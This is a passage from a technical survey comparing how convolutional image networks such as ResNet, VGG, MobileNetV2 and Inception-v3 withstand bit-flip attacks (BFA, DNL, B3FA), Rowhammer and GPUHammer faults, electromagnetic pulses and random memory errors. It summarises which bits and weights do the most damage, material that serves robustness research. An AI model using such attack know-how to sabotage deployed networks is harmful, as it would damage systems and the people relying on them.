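| ShuffleNetV2 0.5 | – | 2.7 | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| MobileNetV2 | – | 2.7 | 1.7 | 2 | 17.3 | – |
| MnasNet 0.5 | – | 2.3 | 1.8 | – | – | – |
| MnasNet 1.0 | – | 1.6 | 1.1 | – | – | – |

The 2021 rerun by Park and colleagues gives the best comparison of architectures because it attacked ten networks with the same code, stopping rule and number of runs. The networks designed for phones were the most fragile. In the most successful runs, flipping a single bit reduced MobileNetV2, both MnasNets and the smaller ShuffleNetV2 to chance accuracy. Park and colleagues attribute this fragility to depthwise convolutions, because the 1 × 1 layer that follows spreads one channel's oversized values into all the others.

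MobileNetV2's weakness also appeared in networks trained on other images. On brain scans, BFA needed 6.6 flips on average for ResNet-18 and 1.7 for MobileNetV2. On photographs of skin diseases, it needed 9.7 for ResNet-50 and 3.5 for MobileNetV2. The difference persists across three sets of trained weights, so it probably comes from the architecture.

Yao and colleagues make a similar claim about the ResNets, which needed the most flips in their experiments, and suggest that residual connections may be the reason. Their results count against this, because MobileNetV2 also has residual connections and needed only two flips, while the standard SqueezeNet has none and needed 18. They also didn't test VGG or AlexNet on ImageNet, so their ImageNet results compare the ResNets with just two compact networks.

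### What is left of the ResNet and Inception advantage

Inception-v3 loses little accuracy to the first few DNL flips, but it has almost no resistance to flips chosen by search and is barely more robust than MobileNetV2. BFA reduced an eight-bit Inception-v3 to random guessing in all 50 runs, using two to six flips.

The ResNets withstand somewhat more flips, eight or nine on average. The results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 fill a gap in the survey, where DNL and 1P-DNL seem to have flipped the same weights. The networks in the two studies have nearly the same accuracy and probably use the same older torchvision weights. Ten DNL flips remove roughly three quarters of their accuracy, while a similar number of searched flips removes nearly all of it. These two networks were not very robust to magnitude selection, so searching for the flips could not reduce their robustness much further.

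For the six networks in Park and colleagues' main comparison, fragility under BFA has a rank correlation of only about 0.1 with mAR10 under DNL. The correlation is this low mainly because VGG-11 was the second most damaged of the six under DNL but needed the most flips under BFA. Leaving it out raises the correlation to 0.4, still far too weak to mean much with five networks. ZeBRA depends on batch normalisation, so Park and colleagues must have used a VGG-11 that includes it, and the survey may have used one that doesn't.

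BFA chooses weights differently from DNL, but it also flips a different bit, uses real images and can reach every layer. Comparing the two attacks is therefore not enough to attribute the resistance of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 to the magnitude ranking rather than to the networks.

Flipping a different bit is unlikely to explain BFA's extra damage. Reversing the sign of the largest weight in an eight-bit layer, stored as 127, would move it by 254 steps, while flipping a top bit moves a weight by only 128. BFA therefore does more damage with smaller changes than that sign reversal, which suggests that it chooses weights better. Access to later layers could matter more, since Rakin and colleagues noticed in 2019 that BFA spreads its flips fairly evenly through a ResNet, while DNL stays within the first ten layers.

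Two 1P-DNL flips in the first ten layers were enough to ruin ResNet-50, so an attacker doesn't need those later layers. Together with the BFA results, this is good evidence that selecting weights by magnitude misses ResNet-50's critical ones. The evidence for Inception-v3 is weaker because two 1P-DNL flips removed only about half its accuracy. Searching only for sign flips in the first ten layers of the survey's own checkpoints would resolve the question for both models.

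### Why counts from different papers don't compare

ResNet-18's flip count ranges from 7 to 33 in the table, although every version has eight-bit weights. The original BFA experiment and the 2021 rerun almost certainly attacked the same weights, since both report an accuracy of 69.50%, but one gives a median of 13 flips and the other a mean of 8.1. They used different numbers of images, and a median of five runs can easily differ from a mean of fifty.

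In the rerun, BFA needed between 2 and 30 flips to ruin the same ResNet-50, depending only on which 64 training images it used. That range is wider than the gap between the average counts for MobileNetV2 and VGG-11. Rakin and colleagues concluded in 2019 that larger ResNets need fewer flips, based on medians of 13, 11 and 11. The rerun's figures of 8.1, 9.5 and 8.4 don't support that trend.

Yao and colleagues report the fewest flips they found, yet their ResNet counts are the highest among the attacks that aim only to ruin accuracy. The limit on available bits probably raised these counts. Stopping rules also affect the counts. When Park and colleagues measured ZeBRA's progress on synthetic images, its runs on ResNet-50 stopped after 4.4 flips on average, but the network still had 12.3% accuracy on real images.

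The attacker's goal can reverse the order in which networks rank by robustness. With T-BFA, forcing every image into one class took the fewest flips on MobileNetV2 and the most on ResNet-18. Making the network classify hens as geese took 9.3 flips on ResNet-34, 13.0 on MobileNetV2 and 16.7 on ResNet-18. When the attack also had to avoid affecting other classes, ResNet-18 became the easiest to attack at 27.3 flips and MobileNetV2 the hardest at 45.3. The hen-to-goose figures are averages of three runs for one pair of classes, and the standard deviations in the last test were between 17 and 30 flips, so that order could change with more runs.

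All these counts are also upper limits on the minimum number of flips needed. ZeBRA never ruined ResNet-50 with fewer than four flips in 50 runs, but one BFA run needed only two, even though Park and colleagues say that ZeBRA guarantees finding the minimum. A high count can mean that a network is robust or that the search missed a smaller set of flips.

### VGG against ResNet

Bai and colleagues report the largest gap between two architectures. Their single-image attack, which makes the network misclassify one chosen picture while leaving its other answers almost unchanged, needed 7.4 flips on ResNet-18 and 69.9 on VGG-16. A second attack, which makes the network misclassify any image carrying a small printed pattern, needed 3.4 flips on ResNet-18 and 164.6 on VGG-16.

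Part of this gap may come from the settings. The single-image attack started with a budget of 5 flips for ResNet-18 but 50 for VGG-16, and it raised the budget only if it failed, so it never tried a smaller budget on VGG-16. However, it used almost 70 flips on average for VGG-16, so 50 often weren't enough. Older methods that Bai and colleagues reran show similar gaps. For example, an attack based on gradient descent used 18.5 flips for ResNet-18 and 197 for VGG-16. VGG-16 therefore does seem much harder to attack in this way.

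Bai and colleagues suggest that VGG's greater width is one reason, but doubling the ResNet's width raised the count for a single image only from 7.4 to 8.5. The single-image attack also changes only the final-layer weights for two classes, so it compares the two networks' final classifiers and provides very little evidence about their convolutions.

Other studies disagree about whether ResNet or VGG is more robust. In *BDFA*, Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021) attacked ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They used BFA and their own version with synthetic images. After 30 flips, ResNet-50 had the lower average accuracy in all four comparisons, for example 3.6% against 11.1% on CIFAR-100 with synthetic images. Yao and colleagues, however, needed more flips for ResNet-20 (21) than for VGG-16 (13) on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 has only 0.27 million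 weights, so the two studies could both be right about the ResNet they tested.

### Attacks with incomplete knowledge

BFA needs the exact weights to calculate its gradients. *A Semi Black-Box Adversarial Bit-Flip Attack with Limited DNN Model Information* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker knows only some of the weight bits, and returns to ranking by magnitude. Its attack, B3FA, looks for filters with large weights and flips the top bit of the largest weight in each. When the attacker knew 80% of a MobileNetV2, 20 flips reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 69.8% to 9%.

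B3FA perturbs weights differently from DNL, although both methods choose large weights. Flipping the top bit of a weight stored as 112 gives −16, so B3FA mostly shrinks large weights towards zero rather than negating them. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, reran B3FA on six convolutional networks with simulated memory faults. With up to 32 flips, the attack reduced only one network to guessing, and in no more than 2% of runs.

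Abumandour and colleagues' own attack requires knowing a network's architecture but not its weights, and it doesn't search for bits to flip. It exploits how "eight-bit" networks usually store their biases, the constants added to each channel, as 32-bit integers. Flipping a high bit in a bias changes it by a huge amount, whatever its value. One random bit flip among the biases lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a median of 75 percentage points, while one among its eight-bit weights typically caused no loss.

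ResNet-50 was the most robust of the six networks. Successful runs took a median of 14 random bias flips to reduce it to chance accuracy, compared with 4 for ResNet-18, and about 10% of runs failed to do so within 32 flips. When the owner kept training the network during the attack, 44% of runs reduced ResNet-50 to chance accuracy, compared with 92% for ResNet-18 and all runs for the other four networks.

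Residual connections can't explain this difference, since both ResNets have them. One possible explanation is the number of biases. With one per convolution channel, ResNet-50 has about 26,600 and ResNet-18 has 4,800, so a random flip may be less likely to hit an important one in ResNet-50. The study used a single checkpoint of each network, none trained on ImageNet, and did not include VGG or Inception.

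It does show that BFA can overestimate how many flips a network survives. On four of the six networks, including ResNet-18, BFA needed 6 to 19 carefully chosen flips, while two to four random flips in the biases were typically enough. Abumandour and colleagues list several other attacks from 2024 to 2026 that target language models or program code, so these add little to the comparison of image networks.

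## Random faults and hardware faults across architectures

Radiation, ageing and heat can flip stored bits without any attacker, and a real attacker often can't choose which bits flip. In floating-point networks, most of the damage from such faults comes from flips in a single exponent bit, which affect most architectures about equally. Where architectures differ, their robustness ranking has little in common with their ranking when an attacker chooses the flips.

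### One random bit

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues estimated how many of a network's weights are vulnerable to a single flipped bit. They counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits removed more than 10% of the network's accuracy. They tested 19 networks with FP32 weights: eight for handwritten digits, six for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. For the digit networks, they flipped every bit of every weight. This would have taken about 942 days for VGG-16 on ImageNet, so for the ImageNet networks they flipped only the highest exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights.

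| Network | Vulnerable weights (%) | Random flips for an even chance of damage |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 49.0 | 45 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 46 |
| AlexNet | 47.3 | 47 |
| VGG-16 | 42.1 | 52 |
| Inception-v3 | 40.8 | 54 |

DenseNet is a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. The last column follows from the shares if bit flips hit all 32 bits equally often and only flips in the highest exponent bit do damage. By this measure, the five architectures are almost equally fragile.

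Inception-v3's low figure is misleading because the network includes extra classifiers that are used only during training, so damaging them afterwards is harmless. When Hong and colleagues left them out, the share rose to 46.5%. VGG-16 then has the lowest share of the five ImageNet networks, but a smaller VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 had 46.2%. The difference between the two VGG-16s is more than half the remaining range across the ImageNet networks.

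The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because about half of all weights are positive, and ReLU usually blocks the damage from an enlarged negative weight. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in one digit network with PReLU, which lets part of a negative signal through, the share rose from 50.2% to 99.2%. Doubling the layer width left the share at 50.0%. Batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random units during training, lowered it by at most 6.3 percentage points.

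The other exponent bits matter much less. In weights between about 0.00003 and 2, the three bits below the highest are 1, so flipping one shrinks the weight. Fraction bits matter least. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no relevant effect from flipping them in ResNet-50, VGG-16 or AlexNet.

### Exponent flips test activation ranges

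A second-order expansion is useless for a change as large as a flip of the highest exponent bit. The channel's output becomes huge regardless of the curvature, and the damage depends on whether a later step limits that output.

Hong and colleagues tested this by capping the activations, the signals that pass between layers, at the largest value each layer normally produced. The caps didn't change the accuracy of the undamaged networks, but the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47.3% to 5.3% in AlexNet and from 41.1% to 12.1% in VGG-16. Because the caps sit at the edge of the normal range, they barely change the network's gradients and curvature on ordinary images. AlexNet's vulnerability still fell by a factor of nine, so the vulnerability test can't have been measuring mainly curvature.

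The damage also depends on how a network stores its numbers. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, demonstrated this on a U-Net that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene. Its encoder shrinks the image, its decoder enlarges it again, and skip connections copy features from the encoder to the decoder. The researchers injected 155,000 single-bit faults and counted the pixels that changed class. Flipping the highest exponent bit again did the most damage.

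The most sensitive parameters were the learned scales γ in batch normalisation. They lay between 0.1 and 2, so flipping the highest exponent bit made them enormous, infinite or "not a number" (NaN), and a NaN spreads to every later result. Hong and colleagues, by contrast, found that corrupting the stored means and variances did negligible harm. A huge variance shrinks the signal, because the network divides by the variance's square root.

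Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues then merged each batch normalisation into the convolution before it. The merged network computes the same function but stores different numbers. After merging, bit flips did less harm in the convolution weights and more in the biases. In the first layer, all 32 biases had been between −1 and 1, and merging pushed 17 of them outside that range. This is a practical case of the rescaling problem, in which networks that compute the same function respond differently to the same kind of fault.

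In the original U-Net, faults in encoder weights changed more pixels than faults in decoder weights. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues attribute this to the skip connections, which carry faults forward. But the first five convolutions also had much larger weights than the rest of the encoder, and the study did not test a network without skip connections. Removing 99% of the parameters made the network more sensitive to each bit flip, because many of the deleted weights contributed almost nothing, though the smaller network also has about a hundredth as many bits that a random fault could hit.

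### Faults at a fixed rate

A memory chip may flip each bit with a small probability, so many weights change at once. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024), in *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, simulated this for four ImageNet networks while testing a defence. They flipped each bit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 for FP32 and FP16, and 1 in 10,000 for eight-bit fixed-point numbers, but never flipped the highest exponent bit. The table gives accuracy before and after the faults for their comparison setting, averaged over ten runs.

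| Network | Weights (millions) | FP32 (%) | FP16 (%) | Eight-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 | 56.6 → 2.7 | 56.6 → 2.8 | 51.2 → 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.2 → 4.8 | 76.2 → 4.4 | 72.3 → 14.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 14 | 75.6 → 7.0 | 75.6 → 3.9 | 71.8 → 16.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 12 | 69.8 → 14.8 | 69.8 → 23.5 | 66.9 → 32.6 |

ResNet-18 is the most robust in every format, losing 79%, 66% and 51% of its accuracy. AlexNet loses the largest share in every format, though only by a small margin in FP16. The order of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169 is uncertain, since the standard deviations are between 2 and 9 points.

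In FP32 and in the eight-bit format, larger networks lost more accuracy. At a fixed flip rate, a larger network receives more flips. In FP32, AlexNet receives about 2 million and ResNet-18 about 360,000. If a few rare flips cause most of the damage, a larger network is more likely to receive one of them. Fixing the number of flips instead biases the comparison against small networks, because 100,000 random sign flips change a much larger share of their weights. How robust large networks appear therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter fixes the rate or the number of flips.

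These networks may have been partly protected. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh use these rows as the baseline for measuring their defence's improvement, but according to their formula, this setting already rescales every layer so that its largest weight is 1 while the faults occur. That rescaling would limit the damage by different amounts in different layers.

In a second paper, *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) exposed every bit of ResNet-18's unmodified weights to random flips at a rate of only 1 in 100,000. Accuracy fell to 0.10% in both floating-point formats, but only to 48.0% in the eight-bit format. At that rate, an FP32 ResNet-18 receives about 3,700 flips, some 117 of them in the highest exponent bit. These 3,700 flips did more harm than the roughly 360,000 in the earlier experiment, which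 spared that bit.

Many random-fault studies don't expose every bit to faults, so their robustness rankings can't be compared with rankings from tests that do. One such study is *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025), in which Swin lost accuracy more abruptly than two other vision transformers.

An average over a whole network also doesn't show how its layers differ. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) scores each layer's sensitivity to faults in percentage points. The highest score is in an early layer in both AlexNet (58 points) and SqueezeNet (32 points), and a small fraction of the layers accounts for most of the sensitivity.

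### Faults in real hardware

Rowhammer is an attack in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip disturbs bits stored nearby. The attacker can flip only the bits that are weak in that chip. Hong and colleagues simulated Rowhammer with fault records from 12 memory set-ups. The same attack on the same network could succeed or fail depending on the memory. When they attacked VGG-16 without control over where the flips landed, they succeeded in 24 of 25 runs on the weakest memory and in 1 of 25 on another.

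They also simulated an attacker who could choose among the weights within physical reach. Out of 20,000 sampled weights, about 3,500 in ResNet-50 were both vulnerable and reachable, compared with 9,500 in AlexNet. Having fewer such weights did not protect ResNet-50. The attack took the same effort on all five ImageNet networks because each had far more usable weights than the attacker needed.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, carried out the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. They attacked five ImageNet networks with FP16 weights, using four different weak bits. For each network and bit they made 50 attempts, each hitting a different weight, and reported the worst result:

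| Network | Undamaged accuracy (%) | Worst result, highest exponent bit (%) | Worst result, fraction bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG-16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26 | 0.02 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| Inception-v3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

Flipping one exponent bit is enough to reduce any of the five networks to chance accuracy, so the results can't rank their robustness. Lin and colleagues report accuracy drops of 56 to 80 points, but the drops differ only because the networks started at different accuracies. The attack did no comparable harm to FP32 weights because none of the vulnerable bits they found lined up with the highest exponent bit in that format. *GPUThor* (2026) has since produced up to 23,500 times as many flips on graphics cards as earlier attacks, and shows that error-correcting memory is not a secure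 defence.

Electromagnetic pulses cause broader damage. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) loaded 4-megabyte pieces of ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and VGG-11 into a memory chip and hit each piece with one pulse, which changed about 6 to 8% of its bits. Floating-point versions of all four networks lost almost all their accuracy. In one piece of ResNet-18, weights that had ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 spanned nearly the whole FP32 range after the pulse.

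The eight-bit VGG-11 had an accuracy of around 70% after the pulse, effectively unchanged from 68% before it. Breier and colleagues attribute this to the redundancy of a large network. But a 4-megabyte piece holds over a third of ResNet-18's eight-bit weights and only about 3% of VGG-11's, so the pulse damaged a much smaller share of VGG-11. The experiment can't distinguish the effect of this difference from that of redundancy.

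The ranking of architectures is even less stable when pulses are aimed at a running device. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) reports 256 trials for each network and pulse timing on a small plug-in accelerator. When the pulse came during the computation, accuracy collapsed in 31% of trials for ResNet-50, 24% for ResNet-18 and 19% for VGG-11. When it came shortly before the computation, VGG-11 collapsed most often, in 29% of trials, followed by ResNet-50 at 27% and ResNet-18 at 18%. The device itself failed in 40% of VGG-11's trials with a pulse during the computation, which may have hidden some accuracy collapses. The pulse could also have corrupted the program instead of the weights.

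Faults in program code can be just as destructive. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied networks compiled into stand-alone programs and counted the code bits that, when flipped, reduce a classifier to guessing. On CIFAR-10, the share was 2.6% for both ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet and 2.7% for DenseNet-121. These architectures were practically tied, since the share for ResNet-50 alone ranged from 2.3% to 3.1% depending on the dataset and compiler. Their lower-precision versions differed more, at 2.2%, 0.8% and 0.5% respectively.

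Chen and colleagues also found many code bits that were vulnerable in every program with the same architecture, whatever its weights. Attacking these bits worked about 70% of the time in a program whose weights the attacker didn't know, compared with 2% for random bits. This vulnerability belongs to the architecture and its compiler rather than to one checkpoint. But it is a weakness in the program's instructions, so it can't explain why networks respond differently to changes in their weights.

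### Random order and chosen order

The next table compares the results for random faults with those for chosen flips. A higher number means a more fragile network in every column except the last.

| Network | Vulnerable to an exponent flip (% of weights) | Accuracy lost to random FP32 faults (%) | mAR10, DNL | mAR10, 1P-DNL | BFA flips needed (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.3 | 95 | 43.5 | 15.7 | 17 |
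| ResNet-18 | – | 79 | 38.6 | 38.6 | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 94 | 31.8 | 99.8 | 11 |
| Inception-v3 | 40.8 | – | 52.1 | 71.3 | – |

AlexNet loses the most to random faults, but it loses the least to 1P-DNL and needs the most flips when they are chosen by search. Inception-v3 has the smallest share of vulnerable weights but needed only 3.2 flips on average in the 2021 rerun of BFA, compared with 8.4 for ResNet-50. Four networks are too few for a useful correlation, the number formats differ, and the survey's ResNet-50 has different weights from the one in the random tests. Still, the reversals are large enough to make a ranking from random faults an unreliable predictor of one from chosen flips.

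Random tests estimate the average effect of a flip, while an attacker looks for the flip that does the most damage. Suppose one network has ten weights whose sign flips are disastrous and 25 million whose flips are harmless, and another has no disastrous weights but many whose flips do slight harm. The first would do better in almost any random test of sign flips but far worse against a competent attacker. Random tests easily miss rare weights like these, since a sample of 20,000 weights from ResNet-50 has only about a 0.08% chance of including any particular weight.

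Even within one network, the effect of a fault depends on which weights it hits. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) compares faults in random weights, in the largest weights and in weights with high relevance scores, which estimate how much each weight contributes to the output. In VGG-16, the weights with high relevance scores, which a random test would not target, were especially sensitive to bit flips.

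## Tests of residual connections, width, normalisation and efficient blocks

The networks compared so far differ from one another in many ways at once. To learn whether one design feature makes a network robust, researchers have to change that feature alone, retrain the network and measure the damage again. They have done this for some of the proposed causes:

| Proposed cause | Changed on its own? | What the experiments measured |
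|---|---|---|
| Residual connections | Yes | Curvature and the shape of the loss |
| Width | Yes | Exponent flips, searched flips and the shape of the loss |
| Batch normalisation | Yes | Exponent flips and curvature |
| Training for flatness | Yes | Exponent flips and searched flips |
| Small depthwise filters | No, inferred from different models | – |
| Size of the stem filters | No, inferred from different models | – |
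| Parallel branches | No, inferred from different models | – |

Unlike DNL, none of these experiments flipped the signs of the largest weights, so applying their results to ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 takes some further reasoning.

### Deleting layers from ResNet and VGG

The idea that residual connections protect a network owes much to Veit, Wilber and Belongie's *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016). They trained a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, then deleted the layers inside one block at a time. The residual connection stayed in place, so the block's output changed from *F*(*x*) + *x* to *x*. Deleting most blocks made no noticeable difference, and deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image did modest harm. Deleting any single layer from a 15-layer VGG reduced accuracy to chance.

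Their explanation is that a residual network contains many paths. Two blocks in a row compute

$$y = x + F_1(x) + F_2\big(x + F_1(x)\big),$$

so a signal can go through or around each block. With *n* blocks there are 2ⁿ paths, or 65,536 in ResNet-50. Deleting a block removes half of them, while VGG has only one path to lose. The protection has limits, though. Deleting ten of the 54 blocks raised the error rate from about 6% to about 20%, and deleting 20 caused a severe drop in accuracy.

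VGG and the ResNet differ in depth as well as in residual connections, and depth could explain part of the difference in results. Each of VGG's 15 layers performs a larger share of the network's computation than each of the ResNet's 54 blocks. Veit and colleagues found similar results in a 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet, but these may not apply to ResNet-50, which has only 16 blocks.

Flipping the sign of one weight in a block's last layer changes only one of the block's output channels, and usually changes *F*(*x*) less than deleting the whole block would. A ResNet that tolerates losing the block should therefore tolerate most sign flips in that layer. This reasoning doesn't cover exponent flips, which can add an error of almost any size to *x*.

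Veit and colleagues deleted only blocks, so their result doesn't cover the stem either. All 65,536 paths in ResNet-50 start from the stem's output. If a flip damages a stem filter, *x* itself is wrong, and the residual connections carry the error forward. DNL's candidate weights include those in the stem, which no residual connection bypasses.

The later blocks determine how much a stem error shrinks or grows. *From Arithmetic to Logic* models this with a gain λ, the factor by which each layer multiplies an incoming error. If each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks is treated as one layer, a stem error would shrink to 19% of its original size with a λ of 0.9 and grow to 460% with a λ of 1.1. A residual connection doesn't fix λ at either value, because *F* can cancel or amplify the error in *x*, depending on training. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019)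 develops a theory of random faults and predicts that a similar result should hold with skip connections, but doesn't test this.

### The loss with and without residual connections

Li, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, made a cleaner comparison by training ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10, along with the same networks without residual connections. They moved each trained network's convolutional and final-layer weights along two random directions and plotted the loss. They first rescaled each direction so that the part corresponding to each filter had the same norm as that filter. Without this rescaling, a network with small weights would look fragile simply because a perturbation of a given size is larger relative to its weights.

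Removing the residual connections made little difference at 20 layers. At 56 layers, it changed the loss surface around the trained network from a smooth bowl to a jagged surface with steep walls, and at 110 layers the surface was worse. With residual connections, the region of low loss had almost the same size and shape at 20 and 110 layers. The 56-layer network without them also needed a lower starting learning rate, so even this comparison did not completely isolate the effect of residual connections.

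Later work weakens the result. *Visualizing, Rethinking, and Mining the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that jagged surfaces appear only around poorly trained networks or in regions where the network does worse than guessing. A 56-layer ResNet without residual connections reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and nearly all the jaggedness in its loss surface lay in these regions. Once a network is reduced to guessing, the shape of the loss no longer affects AR.

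*PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) measured curvature directly by estimating the trace of the Hessian, the sum of every weight's own curvature *H*, for ResNets with 20 to 56 layers. Removing the residual connections raised the trace slightly at every depth. It also lowered accuracy, from 92.0% to 90.7% at 20 layers and from 93.6% to 87.4% at 56.

Both studies therefore suggest that residual connections make the loss somewhat flatter on average, but the damage from a few sign flips depends on the particular weights flipped. If a million weights have a curvature of 1 and one has a curvature of 1,000, the mean is 1.001, and neither a random direction nor the trace would reveal the outlier. Rescaling a network also changes the trace, but not the damage from a sign flip. Summing *w*²*H* over the network would avoid the rescaling problem.

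Residual connections explain little about the two networks in question. All five ResNets in the survey have them, but only ResNet-50 collapsed when gradients helped choose which weights to flip. MobileNetV2 also has them, but two DNL flips ruin it. AlexNet has none, yet its mAR10 of 43.5 under DNL is slightly better than ResNet-101's 45.5. Inception-v3 has none either, so any resistance it has to the first few flips must come from something else.

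### How much of a filter one flip changes

The number of weights in a filter affects how much a single flip can change it. A sign flip moves the weight *wᵢ* by 2|*wᵢ*|, and the length of the whole filter is ‖*w*‖ = √(*w*₁² + … + *wₙ*²). The relative change is therefore

$$\frac{2|w_i|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

If all *n* weights have the same magnitude |*w*|, then ‖*w*‖ = |*w*|√*n* and the relative change is 2/√*n*:

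| Filter | Weights *n* | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 depthwise | 9 | 0.67 |
| 3 × 3 stem filter on a colour image | 27 | 0.38 |
| 7 × 7 stem filter on a colour image | 147 | 0.16 |
| 3 × 3 over 64 channels | 576 | 0.08 |

These values are the minimum relative change from flipping the sign of a filter's largest weight. The change is larger when the weights have uneven magnitudes, and it reaches 2 if all the other weights are zero. For example, the edge detector with rows (1, 2, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (−1, −2, −1) has a length of √12, or about 3.46, so flipping the 2 gives a relative change of 1.15.

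Multiplying the whole filter by a constant changes the magnitude score but not this ratio, so the ratio is a fairer basis for comparing filters that have different scales after training. Rescaling a single input channel can still change the ratio, because it changes only the part of the filter that reads that channel. Depthwise filters don't have this problem because they read only one channel.

If the inputs vary independently around zero with equal spread, the ratio also equals the typical error in the filter's output divided by its typical output. Neighbouring pixels don't vary independently, however. Here is the same calculation when the inputs have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair:

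| 3 × 3 filter | Typical output | Typical error after one flip | Error divided by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, one 2 flipped | 1.10 | 4 | 3.7 |
| Average of nine weights of 1 | 8.59 | 2 | 0.23 |

The edge detector's positive and negative weights nearly cancel on smooth patches, so its normal output is small. A flip disrupts this cancellation and causes an error several times larger than that output. The averaging filter has the same shape but about one-sixteenth of the relative error. The pattern of weights a filter learns can therefore affect its relative error more than the filter's size does.

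The survey's results also show that stem filter size alone doesn't predict how ResNet-50, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3 rank in robustness. ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet both begin with 64 filters of 7 × 7 on a colour image, so the formula gives the same minimum for both, but one DNL flip removes 6.7% of ResNet-50's accuracy and 87.3% of GoogLeNet's. Inception-v3 begins with 3 × 3 filters, for which the minimum is more than twice as large, and loses only 1.7%. The flipped weights need not all be in the first layer.

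### Width

A wider network has more channels in each layer, so each filter in the next layer has more weights. Doubling the width turns a 3 × 3 filter over 64 channels into one over 128, and the relative change for equal weights falls from 0.083 to 0.059. Widening doesn't reduce the relative change for filters in the first layer, which always read three colour channels, or for depthwise filters, which always read one. However, adding filters to the first layer makes each damaged one a smaller part of that layer's output.

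Three experiments varied width on its own. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues compared a small CIFAR-10 network with a version twice as wide. Nearly the same share of weights was vulnerable to a single bit flip in each (46.6% and 46.8%), so the number of vulnerable weights rose with the size of the network, from about 92,000 to 364,000. This test was unlikely to detect any benefit from larger filters, because an exponent flip can make one weight large enough to overwhelm a filter of any size.

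Bai and colleagues found a small benefit from doubling ResNet-18's width, but their attack changes only the final layer, so the result doesn't show how width affects early convolutions. They also cite earlier studies in which networks with more capacity withstood bit flips better.

Li and colleagues widened a 56-layer ResNet by factors of two, four and eight. As width increased, the jagged regions of the loss surface disappeared and the low-loss region broadened. This is the strongest of the three results in favour of width, but it concerns random changes to all the weights at once.

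*From Arithmetic to Logic* seems to predict the opposite. In its analysis, wide layers suffer more because the systematic part of the squared error grows with *n*². But the analysis flips every bit with a fixed probability, so a filter with twice as many weights receives twice as many flips, whereas the formula above is for a single flip. The paper also compares the squared error with the unsquared signal. For random sign flips, the systematic part is the same fraction of the squared signal at any width.

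In the survey, the larger RegNetY models are generally wider than the smaller ones and lose more accuracy to ten DNL flips. This counts against width having a large protective effect, but it isn't evidence that width does harm, because the models also differ in depth and trained weights.

### Depthwise filters and uneven weight ranges

A 3 × 3 depthwise filter has only nine weights, so the others do little to dilute the effect of a flip in one of them, and the next layer spreads the error to every channel. This is consistent with the fragility of the MobileNets, MnasNets and ShuffleNets, whose family averages for mAR10 under DNL are all above 90.

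The EfficientNets also rely on depthwise filters, but they include both the model with the lowest mAR10 under DNL, B5, and the fragile B3. The filters they share can't explain a difference that large. B5 may be robust because of how it was trained. It is more accurate when undamaged (85.9%) than the larger B6 (83.8%) and B7 (84.4%), so its weights probably come from a different training recipe.

ConvNeXt uses 7 × 7 depthwise filters, for which the minimum relative change is 0.29 instead of 0.67. Its average mAR10 of 34 is consistent with larger depthwise filters being safer. But ConvNeXt also differs from MobileNet in its normalisation, activation function, size and training, and Galil and colleagues don't report how many flips hit depthwise filters. A direct test would replace the depthwise layers of one MobileNet with ordinary convolutions, retrain both versions the same way and repeat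 the flips.

Engineers have studied another weakness of depthwise layers in more detail. Converting weights to eight-bit integers also perturbs them, because each weight is rounded. If a whole layer shares one scale, the largest weight sets the size of the rounding step. For example, if one filter has weights up to 10 and another has weights up to 0.05, the step is about 0.08. Every weight in the second filter then becomes 0 or ±0.08, and the filter loses most of its pattern.

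MobileNets tend to have such uneven ranges. *Low Power Inference for On-Device Visual Recognition with a Quantization-Friendly Solution* (2019) traces the problem to depthwise filters whose weights are all close to zero:

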